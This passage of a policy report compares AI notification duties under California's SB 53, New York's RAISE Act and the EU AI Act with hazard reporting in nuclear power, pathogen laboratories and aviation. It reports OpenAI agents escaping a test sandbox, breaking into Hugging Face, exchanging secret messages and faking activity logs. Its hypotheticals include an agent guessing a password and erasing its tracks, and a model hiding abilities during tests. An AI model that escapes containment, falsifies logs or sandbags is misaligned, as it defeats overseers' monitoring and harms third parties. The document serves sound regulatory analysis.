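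The other argument for advance warning concerns models that a company uses only internally. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that outsiders can follow a public model through user reports, press coverage and independent research, but have no such signs for an internal one. An internal model may also be riskier, because staff often use versions that comply with any request, and may let those versions change the company's code or start training runs. If the developer in the example had started using its model internally on 16 March and never released it, a notice about the precautionary decision could have been the only way for officials to learn that the model existed.

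But a notice gives officials only the developer's account. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee internal models, but only oversight could compel companies to provide it. Internal models also change continuously, without the fixed versions that customers expect, so a notice sent in March may be out of date by June. A clause can address this by requiring a new notice after any material change, but officials still couldn't learn from it about a model that the company never tested.

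Incidents are easier to define than capabilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that incident reports can also uncover sources of harm that regulators had not thought to look for. They may cost less than other kinds of oversight, because a company has to report only when something happens, and officials can ask for more detail about serious cases. Incident reports are also useful because advance warnings based on tests before release would miss some of a model's abilities. According to Neilon, users have repeatedly drawn new abilities out of released models with clever prompts and added software, so those tests may seriously underestimate what a model can do.

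Incidents are not always easy to observe, though. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Faults in a cloud service are far less serious than a catastrophe, but the figure shows how much automated monitoring can miss even in a running commercial product. Developers may never notice harm that is spread thinly over many people. Incident totals can also mislead, because a raw count cannot distinguish a more harmful system from one that more people use (*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 2026).

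Incident reports offer only a partial common standard. New York has adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, so two important state laws now share one. But Sidhu and colleagues found that definitions elsewhere conflict, especially over near misses. The EU's AI Act and the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, define incidents mainly by harm that has occurred. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts events that nearly caused harm. California's definition mostly requires injury or other harm, but includes some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control.

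The most serious objection to relying on incident reports is that some harms cannot be undone. A report that someone has used a model to start an epidemic may help doctors and investigators, but it comes too late to prevent the outbreak. Advance warnings are therefore worth many false alarms when the threat is a biological weapon. Incident reports may be enough for harms that are frequent and reversible. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses, and a clause can cover all three with separate triggers.

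Notification clauses need separate wording to cover near misses. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a design for reporting flaws in AI systems, accepts reports of hazards as well as incidents so that fewer problems are missed, though this means more sorting when reports arrive. Mengesha gives an example that shows why a drafter might accept the extra sorting, in which a model copies itself out of the company's control but then fails to improve itself. A clause limited to actual harm would not require a notice, because the model has hurt nobody yet. A clause limited to capability thresholds would not require one either if the company had already reported everything it knew the model could do.

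## How nuclear power, pathogen laboratories and aviation report hazards

American nuclear plants, pathogen laboratories and aircraft manufacturers have to report certain hazards even when nobody has been hurt. Their rules specify which events require a report, when it is due, and which office receives it, all of which AI developers' promises to notify the government leave open. But each of these industries also has a regulator that can withdraw permission to operate, which frontier AI in the United States lacks.

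### Nuclear power plants

In 1983, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, established its requirements for reporting events short of an emergency. According to NRC training material, event reports are meant to aid emergency response and to feed operating experience back to the plants.

A plant's first report is a phone call to the NRC Operations Center. The rule behind it is 10 CFR 50.72, and the online federal code has the current text in the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*. The plant must call as soon as practical, and at the latest within these limits:

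- One hour, if the plant declares an emergency, or if staff depart from the operating limits in its licence under a provision for emergencies.
- Four hours, if those limits force a shutdown, if the system that protects the reactor activates while the reactor is running, or if the plant plans a news release or tells another agency about a safety matter.
- Eight hours, if the plant's condition is "seriously degraded", if a fault could have stopped a vital safety system from working, or if a contaminated person needs treatment at an outside hospital.

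Few of these events injure anyone, and a plant can identify several of them without judging how dangerous they were. If a faulty signal causes the protection system to shut down a running reactor, the plant still has to call the regulator. The news-release trigger is just as easy to apply, and it should keep the regulator from learning about a problem from the press.

Other triggers need interpretation, such as an "unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety". Plants can consult the NRC's *Event Report Guidelines*, which cover both the phone call and the later written report. Plants are also exempt from reporting the failure of a single component if a backup in the same system was available to do the job.

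A nuclear plant's duty to report continues after the first call. While the event lasts, the plant must immediately report any worsening, the results of its assessments, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". It must also keep a line open to the NRC if the agency asks. An AI developer could similarly acknowledge uncertainty in a short first notice, then send updates as test results come in.

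These calls take little time. PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* gives the NRC's estimate of 563 responses a year from all types of licence holder, taking 281.5 hours in total, or half an hour each. The NRC also publishes optional worksheets that show the order in which its staff will ask for information, which helps callers avoid delays.

The written report is due within 60 days of discovery, under 10 CFR 50.73. The eCFR's *Licensee event report system* requires it to explain the event clearly enough for someone who knows reactors but not that particular plant. The report must include the cause of each failure, if known, and how staff discovered it, along with what backup equipment was available, similar past events at the plant, plans to prevent a recurrence, and the name of a person the NRC can call. If the event is unusually complex or significant,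 the NRC can demand more information in writing.

Suppliers have a separate duty under 10 CFR Part 21, which the NRC's *Reporting Requirements* lists under "Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance". It applies to a defect in a safety-related part that could create a substantial safety hazard, so a pump manufacturer may have to report a flaw before any pump fails. The company generally has 60 days from discovery to evaluate the problem, and must send an interim report if it needs longer. Once it confirms a defect, it has five working days to inform a director or responsible officer, who has two days to notify the NRC and 30 days to send a written report. The NRC could therefore wait more than two months for confirmation, but unlike any of the AI developers' promises, the rule prevents a company from extending its evaluation indefinitely without telling the regulator.

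Under Part 21, a director or responsible officer who knowingly and consciously fails to give notice can personally face a civil penalty. The NRC can fine plants more than $300,000 per violation per day, or modify, suspend or revoke their licences.

The NRC supplements plants' own reports by stationing resident inspectors at power plants. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) requires each plant to give these inspectors office space and immediate access to the site. The agency also tracks plants' performance through its Reactor Oversight Process, which covers reactor safety, radiation safety and safeguards. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, an executive order from President Trump requires the NRC to revise that process.

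Reporting rules are also changing. The NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) cut back reports of events with little safety significance, and in September 2026 the agency proposed a broader overhaul of reactor regulation. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists updates to the rules on non-emergency events and defects. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) gives March 31, 2027 as the final publication date for what appears to be the same proposal. The NRC also finalised a new licensing route, Part 53, in March 2026. Plants that use it will have a duty of immediate notice matching that of older plants, as set out in the eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants*.

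### Dangerous pathogens and toxins

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the US government has listed because they could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. They include the anthrax bacterium, Ebola virus and botulinum neurotoxin. A laboratory generally has to register with the Federal Select Agent Program before it can possess them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the programme jointly.

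A laboratory that discovers a theft or loss must immediately notify the programme and the appropriate law enforcement agencies, even if it has since recovered the material. It must also immediately notify the programme of a release, meaning that a worker has been exposed to an agent or that an agent has escaped primary barriers such as a safety cabinet. The laboratory must then submit a written report on a standard form within seven calendar days. The main human-health version of these rules is 42 CFR 73.19.

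Since the mid-2010s, the programme's annual reports have typically counted around 200 releases a year, about ten losses and hardly any thefts. Under this definition, a release can be a needle stick or a spill in the wrong part of the laboratory, and very few releases lead to illness. Many losses turn out to be inventory mistakes. The rule therefore produces many reports of events that prove harmless, but it also creates a chance to treat an exposed worker or start a search early.

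After a report, the programme can ask for more information, inspect the laboratory, require corrections, or suspend or revoke its registration. Civil penalties can reach $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustment for inflation. In 2008 Texas A&M University agreed to pay $1 million after violations that included failing to report a worker's infection with *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a feverish illness that can last for months. The infection happened in 2006 and had to be reported immediately, but the CDC learned of it the following year, after a campaign group obtained university records.

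### Aircraft defects, accidents and near misses

Aircraft manufacturers report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs. Under 14 CFR 21.3, a manufacturer must report a failure or defect that it determines has caused any of thirteen listed occurrences, including fires, engine failures and interference with normal control of the aircraft. It must also report a defect that it determines could cause one of these occurrences, if the defective product has left its quality system. The report is due within 24 hours of the determination, with extra time over weekends and holidays.

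If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or stop flying them. It can also fine a manufacturer that doesn't report. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about large aircraft during certification, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each knowing violation.

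Aircraft operators must immediately notify a different body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), of an accident or certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. They must also file a written report within ten days of an accident. The NTSB investigates and makes recommendations but cannot order anyone to follow them. The FAA handles enforcement and can fine operators or act against their certificates.

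Near misses in aviation can be reported through a separate confidential scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976 with FAA funding. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report a mistake or hazard before an accident happens. NASA analysts read the reports, remove details that would identify the people involved, alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards, and add many of the reports to a public database. ASRS has recently received about 100,000 reports a year, and more than two million in total.

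Reporting to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is voluntary. The FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who filed it, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If someone broke a rule unintentionally and reported it within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the fine or certificate suspension. This works partly because the reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend them.

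| Report | Trigger | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear event notice | Listed events, most of them without injury | One, four or eight hours, usually from the event | NRC Operations Center |
| Nuclear written report | Listed events, including some that need no phone call | 60 days from discovery | NRC |
| Nuclear defect report | Defect that could create a substantial safety hazard | Two days after a responsible officer learns of it | NRC |
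| Select agent report | Theft, loss or release | Immediately on discovery, with a form within seven days | CDC or Agriculture Department, and police for theft or loss |
| Aircraft defect report | Defect that has caused, or could cause, a listed occurrence | 24 hours from the manufacturer's determination | FAA |
| Aircraft accident notice | Accident or listed serious incident | Immediately, with a written report within ten days of an accident | NTSB |
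| ASRS report | Any hazard or mistake (voluntary) | Ten days to qualify for the waiver | NASA |

### The disabled alert on the 737 MAX

Boeing began delivering the 737 MAX in May 2017. Within several months, its engineers found that a cockpit alert did not work on most of the aircraft. The alert was supposed to tell pilots when readings differed between the two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing had intended it to be standard, but the software activated it only if the airline had bought a separate optional display.

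A Boeing review concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety, and the company planned to fix it in a later software update. Boeing did not tell the FAA. On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after one of these sensors gave a false reading and automatic software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing told the FAA about the alert that November. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people, and Boeing publicly described the alert's history on May 5. On May 15, Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told a congressional hearing that he was not happy that Boeing had taken 13 months to tell the agency.

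Earlier notice might not have prevented either crash, since the FAA also rated the risk as low when it reviewed the problem in late 2018. But Indonesian investigators later listed the missing alert as a contributing factor in the Lion Air crash. Pilots on the aircraft's previous flight had encountered the same faulty sensor, but without the alert they could not record the sensor disagreement, which would have helped mechanics find the fault.

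The defect rule was poorly suited to this case. Its 24-hour deadline starts when the manufacturer determines that a defect has caused or could cause a listed occurrence, and Boeing had decided that this one was harmless. A missing warning also doesn't clearly match any of the thirteen listed occurrences. So even in a heavily regulated industry, the deadline did little good when the company controlled the decision that started it, and Google DeepMind's promise has the same weakness.

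Boeing's discovery that the delivered aircraft did not match its intended design would have been a better trigger for a report. Boeing could have reported the mismatch and still argued that it was harmless. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to report that a safeguard described in its safety framework was not working on a released model, whether or not the developer thought anyone had exploited the gap.

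### What carries over to frontier AI

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) notes that governments already license air travel and power generation, and suggests that requiring a licence to develop or deploy the most capable AI models might be justified, though it would be an especially demanding form of regulation. Licensing would make a notification clause much stronger, since a developer that hid a dangerous result could lose the right to release its model.

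Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that the falling cost of training would make licences hard to enforce, and that licensing would concentrate the industry in a few companies, leaving everyone exposed to the same flaws. These are serious objections to requiring permission, but they have much less force against a duty to notify, which does not stop anyone from building a model. A small developer outside the scheme could still build a dangerous model without officials knowing, but the companies inside it would have to notify them.

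In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor raise another objection, which applies more directly to notices. They argue that a model's safety depends largely on the setting in which people use it. A persuasive email can be marketing or fraud, and the model drafting it often lacks the context to distinguish the two. A cracked turbine blade, by contrast, is dangerous on any aircraft. On this view, a "defect report" for a model's ability in virology makes little sense, because the same ability helps people design vaccines.

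The select agent rules require laboratories to report when they lose control of the anthrax bacterium, even though it is useful to vaccine researchers and the law does not treat it as defective. A developer could likewise report stolen model weights without settling whether the model is good or bad overall. The comparison is weaker for dangerous capabilities. The government decides which pathogens go on the select agent list, and a laboratory usually knows what it is holding, but an AI developer has to discover what its model can do and may be the only one in a position to do so.

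Another difference is that the older industries can measure some of the hazards they must report. A nuclear plant must file a written report if an airborne release, averaged over an hour, exceeds 20 times the applicable concentration limit in an area open to the public. No instrument measures how much a chatbot helps a novice make a pathogen. However, the older industries also rely on judgement. The nuclear reporting criterion "seriously degraded" is about as vague as many AI thresholds, but the NRC publishes guidance on how to apply it, and its inspectors can challenge a plant's interpretation. AI developers have more freedom to interpret their own thresholds, so their clauses need triggers that depend less on interpretation.

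Automatic shutdowns at nuclear plants suggest a possible trigger for notifying the government. A developer could promise to notify officials whenever it halts a training run, withdraws a model or switches off a feature for safety reasons. Each of these actions is recorded, and officials would not have to wait for agreement about what the model can do. The drawback is that staff might hesitate to stop a run if they then had to notify the government. A nuclear plant partly avoids this problem because its protection system can shut down the reactor without a manager's decision.

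Resident inspectors would be harder to copy. None of the AI developers' notification promises provides for a government official inside the company. Unlike an official who only receives notices, an inspector at a plant can compare a report with the control room's records and ask why the plant did not report an earlier event. At an AI company, an on-site inspector would be most useful for models that the company never releases, but would need strict rules about what could leave the building and enough technical skill to follow rapidly changing code.

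ASRS may be the easiest model to adapt. *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (Shrishak, 2023) argues that AI regulation should follow aviation and collect near misses as well as serious incidents. A neutral body could take confidential reports from engineers even without agreement on capability thresholds. But ASRS offers pilots protection from losing their certificates, which AI engineers don't have. Engineers are more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit for breaking a confidentiality agreement, so an AI scheme would have to protect them from their employers.

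An AI version of ASRS would also receive far fewer reports. NASA can remove a pilot's name and leave an account that could have come from thousands of flights. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so a description of an unusual training failure might identify the company, and perhaps the team, even without names. The system would probably have to publish findings that combine several cases, or delay publication, and send the full details only to people who could act on them.

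## Filing reports in California and New York

Laws in California and New York specify what triggers a report to government, when it is due and who receives it, but they mainly cover incidents. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its model usually has no incident to report to either state until the model causes serious harm. Even a break-in by an AI agent can fall outside the definition of an incident.

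### Which developers California covers

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so further training can push a model over the threshold.

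SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but only "large" ones face a civil penalty for failing to report. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money and had little revenue would face no fine under SB 53 for failing to report an incident.

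### What counts as a critical safety incident

Two of the four parts of the definition depend on the term "catastrophic risk". This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
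- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The act excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than another such model. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a chatbot's advice on pathogens because textbooks contain similar information.

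A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

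The first part excludes most thefts of model weights at the time a report would be most useful. If an intruder copied the weights of a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer would not have to report the theft under this part until someone was hurt. The act's whistleblower provisions contain a broader definition that also counts access to weights that leads to property damage, but the narrower definition applies when deciding whether to file.

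The second part is harder to interpret. It most naturally means harm on a catastrophic scale, but SB 53 does not settle whether smaller harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. Suppose a terrorist releases a pathogen with a model's help, and it kills three people but could have killed thousands. A developer could argue that the catastrophe never materialised, while a prosecutor could answer that the risk was catastrophic and that harm resulted from it.

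Only the fourth part can apply before anyone suffers harm, which makes it the closest that SB 53 comes to near-miss reporting.

### California's deadlines, summaries and penalties

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Under the enacted text, a developer that overlooked an incident for months would still have 15 days after finding it, although a California Assembly analysis of the bill described the limit as 15 days from the incident itself. On the reporting form, the developer gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to, whereas a nuclear plant must keep its regulator informed while an event lasts.

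If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to disclose it to "an authority" appropriate to the incident, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The developer has to choose the authority, which for a pathogen release could plausibly be the FBI, the local police or a health department. The act does not make clear whether this disclosure replaces the 15-day report to Cal OES, so a careful developer would send both. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet the definition, so a company that catches a user planning an attack with its model, before any harm, has no duty under this rule to warn anyone.

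Every three months, large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Of SB 53's provisions, this one most resembles an advance warning, because it does not depend on an incident and it covers models that the public cannot see. But a developer can replace the quarterly schedule with another "reasonable" one by specifying it in writing. A company that never assessed a particular danger would also have nothing to summarise about it, although its published framework must describe how it assesses and manages risk from internal use.

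Developers may eventually be able to report under a federal standard instead. Cal OES would first have to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent to California's. A developer would then declare that it intended to follow that standard, which would not have to require any report to California. A developer that broke the federal standard after declaring this would violate SB 53. Because guidance documents qualify, California could in effect make voluntary federal guidance binding on companies that chose this option.

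The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. It applies to large developers that fail to report an incident or send a required summary, make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, or do not follow their own frameworks. For any company over the revenue threshold, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### California's first year

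Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a secure portal where developers and the public can file incident reports confidentially. Developers also use it to submit their summaries of internal risk. State public-records law does not give outsiders access to the reports or the summaries, and Cal OES's first annual report, with anonymised and aggregated incident information, is not due until 2027. It is therefore hard to tell how many reports, if any, developers have filed.

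The first public test of the definition came in July 2026. OpenAI was internally evaluating its models' hacking ability, with the usual safety filters switched off, when the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) in Mission Local. OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly, and a spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

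KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says no report was due because SB 53 covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". The first reason leaves out the part of the law's definition of a covered incident that deals with deception. The second is broader than the statute, which excludes evaluations only in that same part, and only those designed to make a model deceive its developer. The California Assembly's background paper for the hearing describes a different kind of test, in which an agent tried to obtain the answers to a benchmark.

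Three parts of the definition plainly did not apply, since nobody reported an injury or damage near $1 billion. Whether the deception part applied is less clear. According to Mission Local, an independent report by METR found that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. If the faked logs were meant to deceive OpenAI's monitoring, the main remaining issue is whether the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. METR published its findings in late August, so Snow may not have known about the logs when he testified. Cal OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which doesn't address deception.

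Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack, but Mission Local reported no penalty or lawsuit under the act. The outlet also found that SB 53 had not covered later disclosures of unauthorised access by Anthropic's and Meta's systems, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked a German website.

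State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI opposed that bill, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI has now asked the state to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This closely describes the Hugging Face attack, but in the passage Engadget quotes, OpenAI asks only for monitoring. Unless the legislature also changed the definition of an incident, a developer could find such conduct and have no duty to report it.

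The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of SB 53, on November 10, 2026. The study describes the law as a system that trusts companies to design their own safety practices and gives officials ways to verify the results. It concludes that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluating AI and ensure that government receives enough information on serious incidents. The second point fits the Hugging Face case, in which Cal OES read the act as giving it no right to a report. The study also predicts that early choices, such as how officials sort incident information and how detailed frameworks must be, will shape the state's approach for years. One of the writers has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the study has moved to OpenAI.

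### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no developer has yet had to report an incident under it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) lists it as chapter 96 of that year's laws. The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the amendments aligned some key definitions with California's but kept a much shorter reporting deadline.

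The final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as SB 53 and the same four-part definition of a critical safety incident. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, though the company can be based in California. It exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to record how they decided whether the act applies to them, including their assumptions about computing power, their affiliates' revenue and their connections to New York.

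A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or of learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that it has. The act does not specify which applies when the two differ, but the second trigger would have little purpose unless the clock started at whichever came first. On that reading, a company could not gain time by delaying its formal decision. Boeing's decision that its faulty alert was harmless kept a 24-hour clock from starting. New York's wording makes it harder for a developer's own judgment to have that effect, although the developer could still dispute what it was reasonable to believe.

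Reports go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must also send DIGIT quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. Unlike in California, they need the office's agreement to use a different schedule.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
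| Incident report | 15 days from discovery, to Cal OES | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief, to DIGIT |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same |
| Summaries of internal risk | Quarterly, or on a schedule the developer specifies | Quarterly, or on a schedule DIGIT agrees to |
| Reporting under a designated federal standard | No copy to the state required | Copy to DIGIT at the same time |
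| Registration | None | Required for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

Registration is New York's main addition. According to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), the portal opened on November 10, and large developers must register by January 1. They must give DIGIT a disclosure statement listing their business names, addresses, major owners and three contacts for officials' inquiries. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes, and pay a share of the office's costs. Operating without a current statement can cost $1,000 a day. The statement doesn't cover what a model can do, but it gives officials someone to contact with urgent questions.

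As in California, the penalties for failing to report an incident apply only to large developers, and the attorney general must sue to collect them. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). It is uncertain how strictly the state will enforce it. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how officials would pursue companies that fail to register.

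Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, with independent safety audits added, so a developer may have to report the same incident to a third state.

### An agent opens files on a government website

Suppose in March 2027 a large developer in San Francisco has an unreleased model collecting public data for its staff. The model guesses a password on a city government's website and opens files that are not public. It changes nothing, and nobody is hurt. Some of the staff using the model work in New York, so both laws apply. The two states define an incident the same way, so the answer in each row of this test applies to both.

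| Part of the definition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Access to model weights that results in death or injury | No | The agent entered the city's system. Nobody touched the model's weights. |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No | The break-in may be an unsupervised cyberattack, but it did not cause deaths, injuries or major damage. |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No | The developer arguably lost control of the agent, but nobody was hurt. |
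| Deception of the developer that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | No | The agent deceived the website, not its developer. |

The developer does not have to file an incident report in either state, and the 24-hour rule does not apply. If it later assesses whether its internal agents could cause a catastrophe, it must include that assessment in its next summary to each state. Officials might then learn of the problem months later, from a summary that may not mention the city's website.

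The answer could change if the agent also deleted the record of its visit from the developer's own logs. That would be a deceptive technique against the developer, used outside any test designed to elicit it. The developer would then have to judge whether the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. It might reasonably conclude that reading some city files did not, but an official could reply that an agent able to break into systems and hide the evidence might do the same at a power company. A cautious developer would file, because the form lets it explain its reasoning and a missed report could cost $1 million.

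The two deadlines would then differ. Suppose staff find the altered logs at noon on 1 March, and a committee decides on 12 March that the event qualifies. If the logs alone were enough for a reasonable belief, New York's deadline is noon on 4 March, eight days before the committee's decision. California's deadline depends on when the developer "discovered" the incident, a term SB 53 doesn't define. It is 16 March if discovery means staff finding the logs, or 27 March if it means the committee's decision.

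### A model crosses a biological threshold

The developer in the earlier example decided on 15 March to strengthen its safeguards and released its model on 20 April. Suppose its tests had been conclusive, and on 15 March it had formally decided that the model could help novices make a known pathogen.

Neither state requires an incident report. Nobody has gained unauthorised access to the weights, so the first part of the definition does not apply. The model may well pose a catastrophic risk, but that risk has not materialised and caused harm, as the second part requires. The third and fourth parts do not apply because the developer has not lost control of the model and the model has not deceived it. The fourth might become relevant if the developer found that the model had deliberately hidden its biology skills during testing, but the developer would still have to consider whether the deception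 subverted its controls or monitoring and increased catastrophic risk.

Officials could still learn about the model from the company's transparency report or its quarterly summary. Both acts require a large developer to publish a transparency report no later than the model's release, summarising its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. In this example the report is due on 20 April. The state would find out at the same time as the public, and the company could redact details to protect public safety or national security. The quarterly summary covers risk from internal use, but the danger in this case comes mostly from what outsiders might do with the model. A company could therefore omit the biological finding and argue that it had summarised every assessment the act required. If it never released the model, officials might not learn of the finding at all.

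New York might be able to close part of this gap by regulation. The RAISE Act allows DIGIT to consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The act's examples include information after an incident and the submission of frameworks, but not notices of dangerous capabilities, so a developer could contest a rule requiring them.

### What company clauses would add

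A clause like Anthropic's old one would have required the developer to report the biological finding to the federal government on or soon after 15 March, up to 36 days before the transparency report. Under the state laws, Cal OES and DIGIT may pass incident reports to federal agencies but do not have to, and in this case there would be no incident report to pass on. A clause would therefore add most to the state laws when a model is dangerous but has not yet harmed anyone, especially if the developer does not plan to release it.

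A company clause could also cover incidents that the state definitions miss. A developer could promise to notify a named agency whenever someone steals its model weights or one of its agents enters a third party's system without permission, whether or not anyone is injured. The second promise would have covered both the Hugging Face attack and the city website incident, with no need to decide whether either involved catastrophic risk.

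Either state could fine a large developer that put such a promise in its statutory framework and then ignored it, or that made a materially false statement about having complied. If removing the clause later was a material change, the developer would have to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so it could not remove the clause as quietly as Anthropic did.

Neither state requires a framework to include a notification clause. A framework must cover capability thresholds and the response to critical safety incidents, among other topics, but it need not say whether the developer will tell a government that a model has crossed a threshold. Including a weak promise, such as Google DeepMind's "aim to share", in a framework required by law would not strengthen it.

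## Filing notices and reports in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the EU about their most powerful general-purpose models, even if nothing has gone wrong and they don't consider the models dangerous, and to report serious incidents. Both duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with an equivalent impact. The Act leaves most of the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, which developers can sign to show that they comply.

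### Advance notices

The developer must first send the Commission a notice. The current text of the Act, in the European Commission's *Article 52*, requires this "without delay", and at most two weeks after a model meets the condition for systemic risk or "it becomes known that it will be met". The condition, set in *Article 51*, is that the model has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the computing threshold in the California and New York laws.

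The two-week deadline for giving notice can pass before training ends. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that the Commission expects developers to foresee when a model will pass the threshold, because they allocate computing resources to large training runs in advance. The notice must include the estimated computing power and the method used to estimate it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

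A developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it presents that argument with the notice, so the Commission still learns about the model. If a developer sends no notice, the Commission can designate the model as one with systemic risk on its own initiative. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to protection for trade secrets. Outsiders can use the list to check whether the Commission knows about a particular model, which none of the companies' clauses would let them do.

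An Article 52 notice may reveal little about a model beyond its size. The *Safety & Security Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, also requires signatories of the Code to give the AI Office two documents that cover capabilities.

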